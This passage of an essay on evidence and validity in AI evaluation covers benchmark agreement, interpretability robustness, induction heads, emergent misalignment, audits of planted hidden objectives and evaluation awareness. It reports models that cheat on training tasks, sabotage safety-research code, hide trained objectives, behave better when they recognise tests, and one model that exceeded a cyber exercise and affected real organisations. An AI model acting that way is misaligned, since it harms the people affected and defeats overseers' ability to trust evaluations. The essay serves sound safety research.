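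Historians could compare how well scientific claims have lasted by the number of independent methods that had supported them, much as John Ioannidis compared medical studies by their design. In 2005 he examined 45 highly cited studies that had reported an effective treatment, and compared them with later research that was larger or better designed. The later research contradicted or weakened the results of 5 of the 6 studies that had not randomly assigned patients to treatments, but only 9 of the 39 that had. In *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, Samuel Ruhmkorff draws on Ioannidis's work on medical research and argues that it is better to base pessimism about scientific theories on the record of a particular field than on the whole history of science.

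## Whether measurements of AI models agree with one another

Perrin's thirteen methods all estimated the same number, so anyone could see how well they agreed. Researchers who study AI models often can't be sure that their methods measure the same thing. If two tests of "honesty" measure different properties, whether their results agree doesn't show whether either test is right.

### How to tell whether two tests measure the same property

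Psychologists have the same problem, because they can't check a test of shyness against shyness itself. In 1959 Donald Fiske and Donald Campbell, whose test for social groups Wimsatt borrowed, proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and calculates the correlation between every pair of measurements.

Suppose researchers rank 50 AI models for honesty and for respect for privacy. They measure each trait with a multiple-choice test and with conversations that people score, which gives four rankings and six pairs to compare. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other. The table shows two invented sets of results.

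| Pairs of rankings | Correlations in case A | Correlations in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Convergent validity means that measures of the same property agree, and the two cases show it equally well. Discriminant validity means that measures of different properties agree less strongly, and only case A has it. In case B, the multiple-choice test of honesty agrees with the conversations about privacy as well as it does with the conversations about honesty, perhaps because the more capable models do better at everything. All four measures in case B may therefore be tests of general ability, but a researcher who looked only at the top row would think she had two good tests of honesty.

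The middle row helps detect a shared failure. If two multiple-choice tests agree much more closely than their subjects would suggest, the format probably accounts for some of the agreement.

### Benchmarks with the same label

Many published measurements of AI models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Seventeen benchmarks concerned capabilities, such as reasoning or knowledge, and the other 39 concerned safety, including bias, privacy and the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers labelled each benchmark by what its makers said it measured, then ranked the models on it.

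They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models scored hardly better than the middle ones. They dropped four more because the scores depended on how a model formatted its answer. The instructions for one of these asked for a single word, but 52 of its questions needed two, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

For the remaining 48, Desai and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings. If no models are tied, this is

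1 − 6 Σd² / (n (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. The table gives their main comparisons, which they repeated separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

| Comparison | All models | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation within capability labels, minus the average within safety labels | +0.29 | +0.21 | +0.38 |
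| Capability benchmarks with the same label, minus those with different labels | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Bias scores from one benchmark for different groups, minus scores from different benchmarks for one group | +0.72 | +0.66 | +0.78 |
| Refusing harmful requests, with not refusing harmless ones | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |

Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed poorly. For bias, refusal and detecting unsafe text, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Capability benchmarks agreed much better, but they lacked discriminant validity, as in case B. Excluding summarising tests, reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another.

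Answers to individual questions gave a similar picture. Desai and colleagues assumed that a model answers a question correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

where θ is the model's ability and b the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they tested whether two separate abilities predicted a model's answers better than one shared ability. They judged the predictions by a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.012 on average for capability benchmarks with the same label, and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label.

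The bias benchmarks give the clearest sign that a benchmark's design affects its scores. Scores for gender bias and race bias from the same benchmark agreed far more closely than scores for gender bias from different benchmarks, even though tests of gender bias should agree with one another.

Desai and colleagues also compared the effects of label and format among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The formats were multiple choice, short answers that a program checks against a key, and free answers that another AI model judges. Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a label. When the researchers classified formats only by whether an AI model judged the answers, a shared label no longer predicted agreement. However, all but one of the refusal benchmarks used an AI judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did. Label and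 format were therefore hard to separate, and this result is weaker than the one for bias.

BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social stereotypes, seems to be mislabeled as a bias benchmark. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Yet according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in 2025 and Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2026. A developer who improved a model's reasoning could therefore appear to have reduced its bias.

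The safety benchmarks could be sound and still agree only weakly, because "bias" may cover several properties that have little to do with one another. Desai and colleagues note that benchmark makers often define their subject vaguely. Two tests can also measure the same thing and be negatively correlated. For example, a general readiness to refuse would raise a model's score on harmful requests and lower its score on harmless ones.

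These correlations also describe differences between models, while most alignment claims are about one model. Two good tests could rank ten almost unbiased models differently and still agree that all ten are almost unbiased. Even so, two benchmarks with the same label don't count as multiple determination until someone shows that they measure the same property.

### Circuits found with different settings

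Interpretability researchers often try to find a circuit, a small part of a network that they think produces a certain behaviour. They estimate how much the model's answer would change if they altered each connection, and keep those with the largest effects. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether this method gives the same result when analysts make different but reasonable choices.

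The test used GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, and a task that many interpretability researchers have studied. Given "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom handed a drink to", the model should continue with "Ann". Mahale listed seven choices that an analyst has to make, including how to disable a connection, how to score the effect and how many connections to keep, and took every option from published software. One option crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Only 7,561 of these found a circuit that met the chosen threshold.

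A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers of the network and how widely it was spread. The chance that two analyses give different statements is

1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of analyses, n is the number that gave a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. It came to 73.2%. The commonest statement, from 41% of the analyses, was that a widely spread circuit in the early layers did the work. The next commonest, from 28%, was that a small circuit in the late layers did.

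Much of this disagreement arose because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and analysts who keep such different numbers of connections will describe different things. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Among random circuits, 38.2% of pairs disagreed, so the method found something real, though not very consistently.

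Even the 27.1% is hard to interpret, because it is an average over small and large circuits. The smallest circuits got only about 51% of the prompts right, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve, so a careful analyst might have rejected them anyway. The largest circuits did much better and never disagreed, but disagreement was unlikely at that size. A circuit of 5,000 connections touches nearly every part of this model, so even random circuits that large all give the same statement.

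The circuits themselves differed, not just the statements describing them. A typical pair shared only 4% of their combined connections, and the two circuits succeeded on the same prompts barely more often than chance would predict. No single choice explained the disagreement. Even when Mahale fixed the scoring method, the choice that mattered most, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed.

The study covers one small model and one task, so its results don't show how often analysts would disagree about a modern model. Mahale has planned a test on a second model but has not yet run it. The results still show that one published circuit is weak evidence for a claim about where a behaviour comes from, unless the researcher has checked that other reasonable settings lead to the same claim. Such a check tests what Woodward calls inferential robustness. It is easier to pass than a test of multiple determination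 because all the settings belong to one method.

### Whether reading activations adds information

A second method adds little if it only repeats what the first has shown. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, add anything to what an observer can learn from the text of a conversation.

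They began by looking for surprising behaviour in real conversations. For example, Google's model Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code that defined a function called randomNum with two inputs, max and min. It said that the function would return numbers from 2 to 9, but the real range was 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI agent renamed the inputs a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made it only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused the mistake.

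The researchers used thousands of such experiments to create questions with known answers. They showed other AI models, called predictors, a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features with short labels. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 questions about Gemma. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

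| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved predictions overall, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The predictors did use the tools' output, which was sometimes useful and sometimes misleading. In one case, Gemma looked up a streamer called "xqc", whom the user had not mentioned, because it had copied the name from another tool's default setting. The natural-language autoencoder produced descriptions of famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

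Karvonen and colleagues examined the output of this autoencoder for 479 changes that altered the behaviour. The output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it explicitly stated that one caused the other in only three cases. Weaker hints were common, but adding them to a prediction based on the conversation raised the AUC by only 0.001, because the conversation already contained nearly all the useful information in them.

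If a tool mostly reflects the text the model has just read or written, its agreement with conclusions drawn from that text is weak support for any explanation. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues note that developers often use such tools in their published safety assessments but seldom report what someone could have concluded from the conversation alone. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much the tool added.

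The researchers also trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. The models improved, but a different model trained on the same data predicted that behaviour just as well. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that models use private information about their own workings when they describe themselves. Such information would have made their accounts a more independent source.

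The negative result has limits. The behaviours were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes, and the predictors could read activations but not alter them, because altering them would have come too close to running the experiment itself. Similar tools have helped researchers find habits that others had deliberately trained into a model. Developers also use the tools to look for a model's unexpressed thoughts, such as a suspicion that it is being tested, and no simple change to the prompt can settle whether those readings are right. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the tools may still be valuable, but that causal claims based on them are only "suggestive evidence".

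### Proposed standards

Several researchers have proposed rules for when to accept a claim about a model's internal workings. Under Mahale's rule, a large share of all defensible analyses must produce the most common claim. The least strict version requires 80%, but the share for GPT-2's circuits was 41%.

*Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) proposes testing a circuit in several languages. Suppose a researcher thinks a circuit controls which gender a model uses when it translates into French. Disabling the circuit should weaken the behaviour. Copying in the circuit's activity from a sentence about a woman should push the translation towards feminine forms. Copying it from a sentence with the same meaning in another language should change almost nothing. The researcher accepts the circuit only if enough of these tests succeed in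 every language, and sets the pass mark by checking how often random circuits would pass.

This rule would catch a circuit that responds only to English spelling, for example. But every test depends on disabling or replacing activations, so a fault in that technique could affect the results in every language. Long varies the setting but not the method, much as Brown did when he tested pollen from one plant after another.

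Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make a causal claim should say in the abstract that the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it and list the assumptions behind it. Researchers should also test at least one of those assumptions and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions were false. The table, adapted from Lin and Liu's, shows why the usual evidence is not enough.

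| Method | Usual evidence | Assumption left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, which copies activity from one run of the model into another | The output changes | The effect does not pass through other parts of the network |
| Steering, which strengthens a feature found by a sparse autoencoder | The behaviour changes | The features are the model's own basic units |
| Probing with ablation, which locates information and removes it | The behaviour gets worse | The information is in one place, and all of it has gone |
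| Causal abstraction, which matches activations to the steps of a simpler model | The two match closely | The search did not find an accidental match |

Later research casts doubt on some of these assumptions. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study in which about a third of the features in a large sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This would be surprising if both had found the model's basic units.

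Lin and Liu checked ten papers and found none with a section listing such assumptions. They report the same for 30 papers, but there the readers saw only abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't tell whether the full papers had such a section. Disclosure matters regardless of these counts, because unless researchers state their assumptions, nobody can easily tell whether two methods make independent ones or could both fail for the same reason.

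In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to specify exactly what quantity they are estimating, what they changed to estimate it, and which explanations the evidence can't distinguish. Suppose one researcher can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, and another makes the model refuse by altering that layer. Both may say they have found where the model "represents refusal", but they have answered different questions. The first has shown only that the activations are correlated with refusal, and the second that changing them can cause it. Neither has shown that the model normally refuses because of that layer.

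A grading scheme could combine these ideas by reserving its highest grade for claims supported by methods with different assumptions. A claim about a circuit that passed Long's tests in ten languages would get a middle grade, because all the tests rely on altering activations. The top grade would require support from a method that could still give the right answer if altering activations were misleading. Following Stegenga, graders would need to compare only the assumptions that someone has reason to doubt.

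Such a scheme could also tempt researchers to try several methods and report only the ones that agreed. To prevent this, graders could require researchers to state, before collecting any results, their methods, their settings, and what result would count against the claim. Researchers would also have to report every method they tried, which Perrin did not do in his 1913 table.

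## Where interpretability, behavioural tests and theory have met

Researchers have used both interpretability and behavioural tests to study at least three phenomena in AI models: induction heads, emergent misalignment and objectives they had planted. Induction heads have the longest record of follow-up research, so they give the best evidence of which claims last.

### Induction heads and copying

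A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that completes repeated sequences. If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley".

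An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, which labels each token with the one before it. In the phrase "Mrs Dursley", the earlier head labels "Dursley" with "Mrs". When the model reaches "Mrs" again, the induction head attends to the token with that label and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text to predict better, without further training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) claims narrowly that induction heads exist and copy repeated text, and more broadly that these heads, including some that match similar rather than identical tokens, account for most in-context learning in models of every size.

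They measured it using the model's loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. They subtracted the average loss at the 500th token of a text from the average loss at the 50th. Early in training this difference jumped to about 0.4, which means the correct token typically got about e^0.4, or 1.5, times as much probability at the later position. The table summarises their six lines of evidence, from 34 models.

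| Evidence | Finding | Weakness as support for the broad claim |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Induction heads and the jump appeared in the same short stage of training | Something else may have caused both |
| Altered design | A change that let one-layer models form induction heads also gave them in-context learning | Convincing mainly for small models |
| Removal | Small models made only of attention layers lost nearly all in-context learning without these heads | Nobody had removed the heads from the largest models |
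| Examples | Some induction heads in a model with 13 billion parameters also translated or matched patterns | Only a few examples |
| Reading the weights | In a two-layer model, the weights showed how the heads copy | The method did not work on models with other kinds of layer |
| Extrapolation | Large models developed much as small ones did | Depends on the other evidence |

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged these weaknesses and rated their evidence for the broad claim in large models as "medium" and correlational. But the evidence from timing, altered design and removal also shared a weakness, because all three relied on the same measure of in-context learning. If that measure mostly reflects copying, it will make copying heads look important whatever else a model can do.

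Removing a head is also partly a behavioural test. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers often infer what a component does by altering it and watching the model's behaviour.

### Whether induction heads drive in-context learning

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives a few examples of a task. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which it cannot copy from the prompt.

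In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. To find the function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples were useless. They then replaced a head's activity with its average from prompts with correct answers, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

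Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function vector scores. But function vector heads usually scored higher on induction than about 90% of all heads, so removing many induction heads would probably remove some function vector heads too. When they spared the strongest function vector heads, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy barely more than removing random heads did, while removing function vector heads still reduced it sharply.

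In the larger models, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads on the measure Olsson and colleagues had used. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models. The two measures therefore capture different abilities, although both are called measures of in-context learning.

Removing a head can also mislead, because other heads may take over its function. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing a model's five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of its gain on an induction test. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small models it tested, but removing the strongest one had weak or unclear effects in the GPT-2 family.

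Şahin, Feucht and colleagues avoided this problem in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) by intervening during training. They trained a billion-parameter model but ignored its predictions wherever it could have found the next token by copying, which was 31.7% of the text. After 5,000 training steps, it completed repeated random sequences 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens made almost no difference.

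At the end of training, the model trained without copying got 19.5% right on 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, about the same as the ordinary model's 20.6%. When the examples in the prompt never included the right answer, it got 22.1% and the ordinary model got 15.1%, so part of the ordinary model's score had come from copying. Yet on the measure from 2022, the model trained without copying seemed to get worse during training.

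Both models did poorly on many of the tasks. The main comparison used only one training run of each, though further runs and a larger model showed similar trends. Still, the results agree with those of Yin and Steinhardt, whose method has different weaknesses. Removing heads can mislead if other heads compensate, and changing the training can mislead if the model then learns the tasks in an unusual way. Together, the two sets of results are good evidence that induction heads do not drive few-shot learning in general.

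The narrow claim has held up better than the broader one, as with Perrin's molecules, though many heads may share the copying. Researchers have also found out why the heads form. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained 60 small models on artificial text, controlling how often a token returned and how reliably the same token followed it. If the same token followed only one time in ten, induction heads never formed. This fits the experiment by Şahin and colleagues, in which removing the reward for copying left only one strong induction head instead of 12. Both groups identified the heads by their attention patterns on repeated random text, so an error in that test could affect both results, but they changed the training in different ways.

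### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without telling the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. Another AI model judged about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions to be misaligned, and about 6% on a wider set of questions fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

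The claim is only that training on one narrow bad behaviour can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Training on insecure code produced no broad misbehaviour when the user in the examples asked for the code for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

Two groups then looked for a cause inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They found a feature that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues took a smaller Qwen model from Alibaba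 and subtracted its average activations during good answers from those during bad ones. Removing the resulting direction greatly reduced misbehaviour, even in models fine-tuned on different data.

The two groups used different models and different ways of finding the cause, so their agreement supports the claim that something fairly simple inside these models controls the misbehaviour. But both groups tested their findings by altering activations and relied on AI judges to recognise misaligned answers. Soligo and colleagues also used those judgements to calculate their direction, so it isn't independent of the behavioural test. A systematic mistake by the judges could therefore have affected both the behavioural and the internal results.

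One OpenAI result did add to the behavioural evidence. In some cases the feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the main behavioural test still detected no misaligned answers. If this holds for other models, developers could use the feature as an early warning.

Later work has reproduced the basic finding but reported different rates. Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about sport produces the effect more reliably than training on insecure code, with up to 40% of answers misaligned. They found it even in a model with half a billion parameters. Betley and colleagues reported rates as high as 50% in the version of their study published in *Nature* in 2026. The rate clearly depends on the model, the data and the questions, so no single percentage is likely to last.

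In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used more realistic training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, and it learned to cheat on coding tasks that Anthropic used to train its models. It then misbehaved more broadly, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in tests that resembled chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Several chat tests would therefore have wrongly indicated that the model was safe, because none of them tested it as an agent.

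### Objectives that researchers planted

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model's objectives are, so nobody can say how often a method gets them wrong. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving a model a known objective. They trained it on made-up documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit many of these supposed flaws and to hide this. It also exploited flaws that it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

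Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. But all three could search data that described the flaws in plain words, so their results were not independent confirmations.

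One model also cannot show how often a method raises a false alarm. For that, auditors need similar models without a planted objective. Suppose a tool reports a hidden objective in 30 of 40 models that have one and in 4 of 40 that do not. A positive report then has a likelihood ratio of

(30/40) / (4/40) = 7.5

Knowing the right answer also lets researchers measure whether two methods fail on the same models. Suppose an interpretability tool and a behavioural test are each tried on 100 models with planted objectives, and each misses 20. If their failures were independent, they would have about 4 misses in common. If they have 15 in common, they share a weakness, and their agreement that a model is clean is much less trustworthy.

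In 2025 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic built an AI agent to repeat the investigation that Marks and colleagues had set. It found the planted objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models and gave an AI investigator different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only prompted the model and read its answers. Some tools that worked well alone did not help the investigator.

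These results are a reason not to count every extra method as extra evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), similarly says it is unclear whether current interpretability methods can deal with the failures that behavioural methods miss.

Error rates measured on planted objectives may not carry over to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that objectives planted through documents were easier to detect than those planted through examples of behaviour, so the success rate depends on the planting method. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even when the models were processing unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data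 made these traces much weaker.

An objective that grew out of a model's main training might leave no such trace. No document would describe it, and it might not fit into a sentence that an auditor could guess. Auditors of an ordinary model also don't know whether there is anything to find. Planted objectives are therefore better for showing that a method fails than for showing that it is reliable. If a tool misses half of the planted objectives, then finding nothing in an ordinary model is only weak evidence that nothing is there.

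### Whether theory predicted anything

A theory gains the most support when it predicts a result before anyone has measured it. Explaining a known result can also count for a lot if the theory could not be adjusted to fit it, as when Einstein's general relativity accounted for the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit. Theories of how AI models learn have so far predicted mostly the direction of an effect, and mostly in small models.

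Emergent misalignment was not a success for theory, because researchers surveyed before the results came out found them highly unexpected. A common explanation since then is that a model learns from its training text to imitate many characters, and that examples of bad conduct make it more likely to act as a bad one. In 2026 Soligo, Turner and colleagues added that broad misbehaviour is easier to learn than narrow misbehaviour. They trained models to give bad advice only on medical questions, but this required an extra penalty for behaving differently elsewhere, and the result was less stable.

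The explanation in terms of character predicts that cheating should not spread to other behaviour when a model has permission to cheat, because cheating then reveals little about the model's character. MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model during training that cheating was acceptable. It cheated almost all the time, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Betley and colleagues had already seen something similar with the security class, so the fall was not very surprising, and no theory predicted its size.

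In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived mathematically how long an induction head takes to form in a simplified transformer, which has to find the right label in a list of N labelled items. At first the model attends to all the items about equally, so the useful signal is weak, and it is weaker in longer lists. They proved that, when N is large, the training time needed to form an induction head grows in proportion to N². Doubling the list should therefore make training take about four times as long, and experiments with the simplified model matched this prediction. But the proof assumes that only three quantities can change during training and that the inputs are perfectly distinct, so the experiments are only weak evidence about ordinary language models.

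Aoyama and colleagues worked with ordinary text and found that induction heads appear after about

570,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates to the model's weights, where B is the number of texts it sees per update and C is their length in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates. The correlation between the formula and the observed results was 0.986. But Aoyama and colleagues had estimated the three constants from training runs they had already observed, so the correlation shows how well the formula fits, which is easier than predicting a new result.

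The formula also seems to conflict with the proof, because doubling the length of the texts reduces the number of updates by about a third. Both can be right. In the simplified task, a longer list only adds wrong answers to choose from, whereas longer ordinary text also contains more repetition to learn from.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, came closer to genuine prediction. They measured how strongly each token in the training data affected different parts of a small model, and calculated which tokens to emphasise to change how it develops. In newly trained models, ignoring the tokens linked to induction heads almost entirely prevented the heads from forming, and giving those tokens more weight made the heads form sooner. The prediction was correct, but this was not a severe test, because these tokens mostly come from repeated sequences, and anyone might guess that a model learns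 to copy less if copying isn't rewarded.

Their other experiment was harder to guess. They trained models to recognise correctly nested brackets, such as (()), using data that also fitted a simpler rule, which is to count whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Only a sequence such as ))(( shows which rule a model has learned, and the training data contained none. According to the theory, if both rules fit the data perfectly, the odds that a model learns rule A instead of rule B are roughly

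n^(λ_B − λ_A)

where n is the number of examples and λ measures how precisely a model must set its weights to follow a rule. The theory describes an ideal learner, and Wang and Murfet acknowledge that ordinary training may not behave in the same way.

Wang and Murfet predicted that adding certain nearly nested sequences would raise λ for the nesting rule and so favour counting. The sequences did raise it, and all 100 new models learned to count. Wang and Murfet also chose sequences that they expected to raise λ for counting and so favour nesting. More models did learn nesting, and the average score on a test of that rule rose from 0.31 to 0.50. But λ fell for both rules, and fell further for nesting. The theory was right about what the models would learn but wrong about the reason, which Wang and Murfet discovered only because they had measured λ as well as the models' behaviour.

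## Shared assumptions behind evidence that a model is aligned

Methods that have little in common could still all wrongly indicate that an AI model is aligned, because the model itself can produce the agreement. It may recognise that researchers are testing it, or its developer may have trained it until it passed the same tests. Perrin faced neither problem when he measured Avogadro's number. His resin grains moved in the same way whether or not he was watching them, and nobody had made them to give a particular value.

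### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that researchers are probably testing it. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results are a poor guide to how it behaves the rest of the time, which is what users need to know.

A model can also recognise a test without changing what it does, so recognition alone doesn't prove that a result is wrong.

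An invented example shows how much recognition could matter. Suppose a misaligned model behaves perfectly in every test it recognises and misbehaves in half of the rest. If it recognises 96% of tests, each test has a 2% chance of exposing it, and it passes 100 separate tests with probability

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

If the model recognised none of the tests, the chance would be about 1 in 10³⁰. The 13% is also too low if the tests are similar, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise most of them.

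An incident in 2026 led to a disagreement about this problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network, and left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they detected that they were in a test.

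Researchers can separate the explanations by changing only whether the model thinks it is in a test. Anthropic tried this after other incidents, in which Claude models had been told they were in a simulation but were connected to the open internet by mistake. Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions, so a belief that nothing was real can't fully explain its conduct. Such a belief would have made the model look worse than it is, since attacking a simulated network harms nobody, whereas in most alignment tests, believing it was being tested would make a model look better.

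Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes how researchers weakened the model's internal representations linked to recognising tests. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, which suggests that recognising tests had been improving its results. But weakening a representation may disturb a model in other ways, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of equally large changes to unrelated representations. The model might also still have recognised tests if the researchers had identified only some of the representations involved.

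### Training against the same tests

A developer who finds misbehaviour in a test will usually try to train it away. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this makes the results companies later report on alignment benchmarks hard to interpret, because training may simply have taught the models to game the benchmarks.

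Training a model differs from the adjustments that misled geologists. When Samuel Haughton divided his estimate of the Earth's age by ten, he changed only the estimate. A developer changes the model itself, and the change may be a real improvement, just as pupils who practise for an exam often learn the subject. A good result after training could mean that the model improved or that it only learned to pass the test, and developers can't find out which by repeating the same test.

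Selection can have this effect even without further training. Suppose a developer makes 20 misaligned versions of a model, each with a 5% chance of passing an assessment by luck, and releases the first that passes. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If developers choose a model because it passed the assessment, the result is poor evidence that the model is aligned, though it would be good evidence about a model chosen beforehand. Developers could reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of both training and selection. This works only if the reserved tests differ enough from the others, since a model that has learned to pass one kind of test may also pass new tests of a similar kind, even if it isn't aligned.

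Interpretability evidence can share assumptions with behavioural tests, even though it comes from inside the model, because researchers may use those tests to label what they find. Suppose they label a feature "deception" because strengthening it makes the model lie in a set of tests. If the feature is later inactive while the model gives reassuring answers, they may count this as a second piece of evidence that the model is honest. Yet they have checked the label only by the feature's effect on behaviour in their tests. If the model deceives people differently in other situations, perhaps using other features, both the tests and the feature could miss it.

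A feature's label can still be informative. A thermometer calibrated against another thermometer gives useful readings in new places, and a feature labeled "deception" could likewise reveal deception in a conversation that looks harmless. Researchers would have more reason to trust the feature if it also detected a kind of deception they had not used to find or check it.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

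Developers often defend their methods as layers of protection, so that if one fails, another will still work. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out how much this depends on the methods failing independently.

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another AI's judgements instead.
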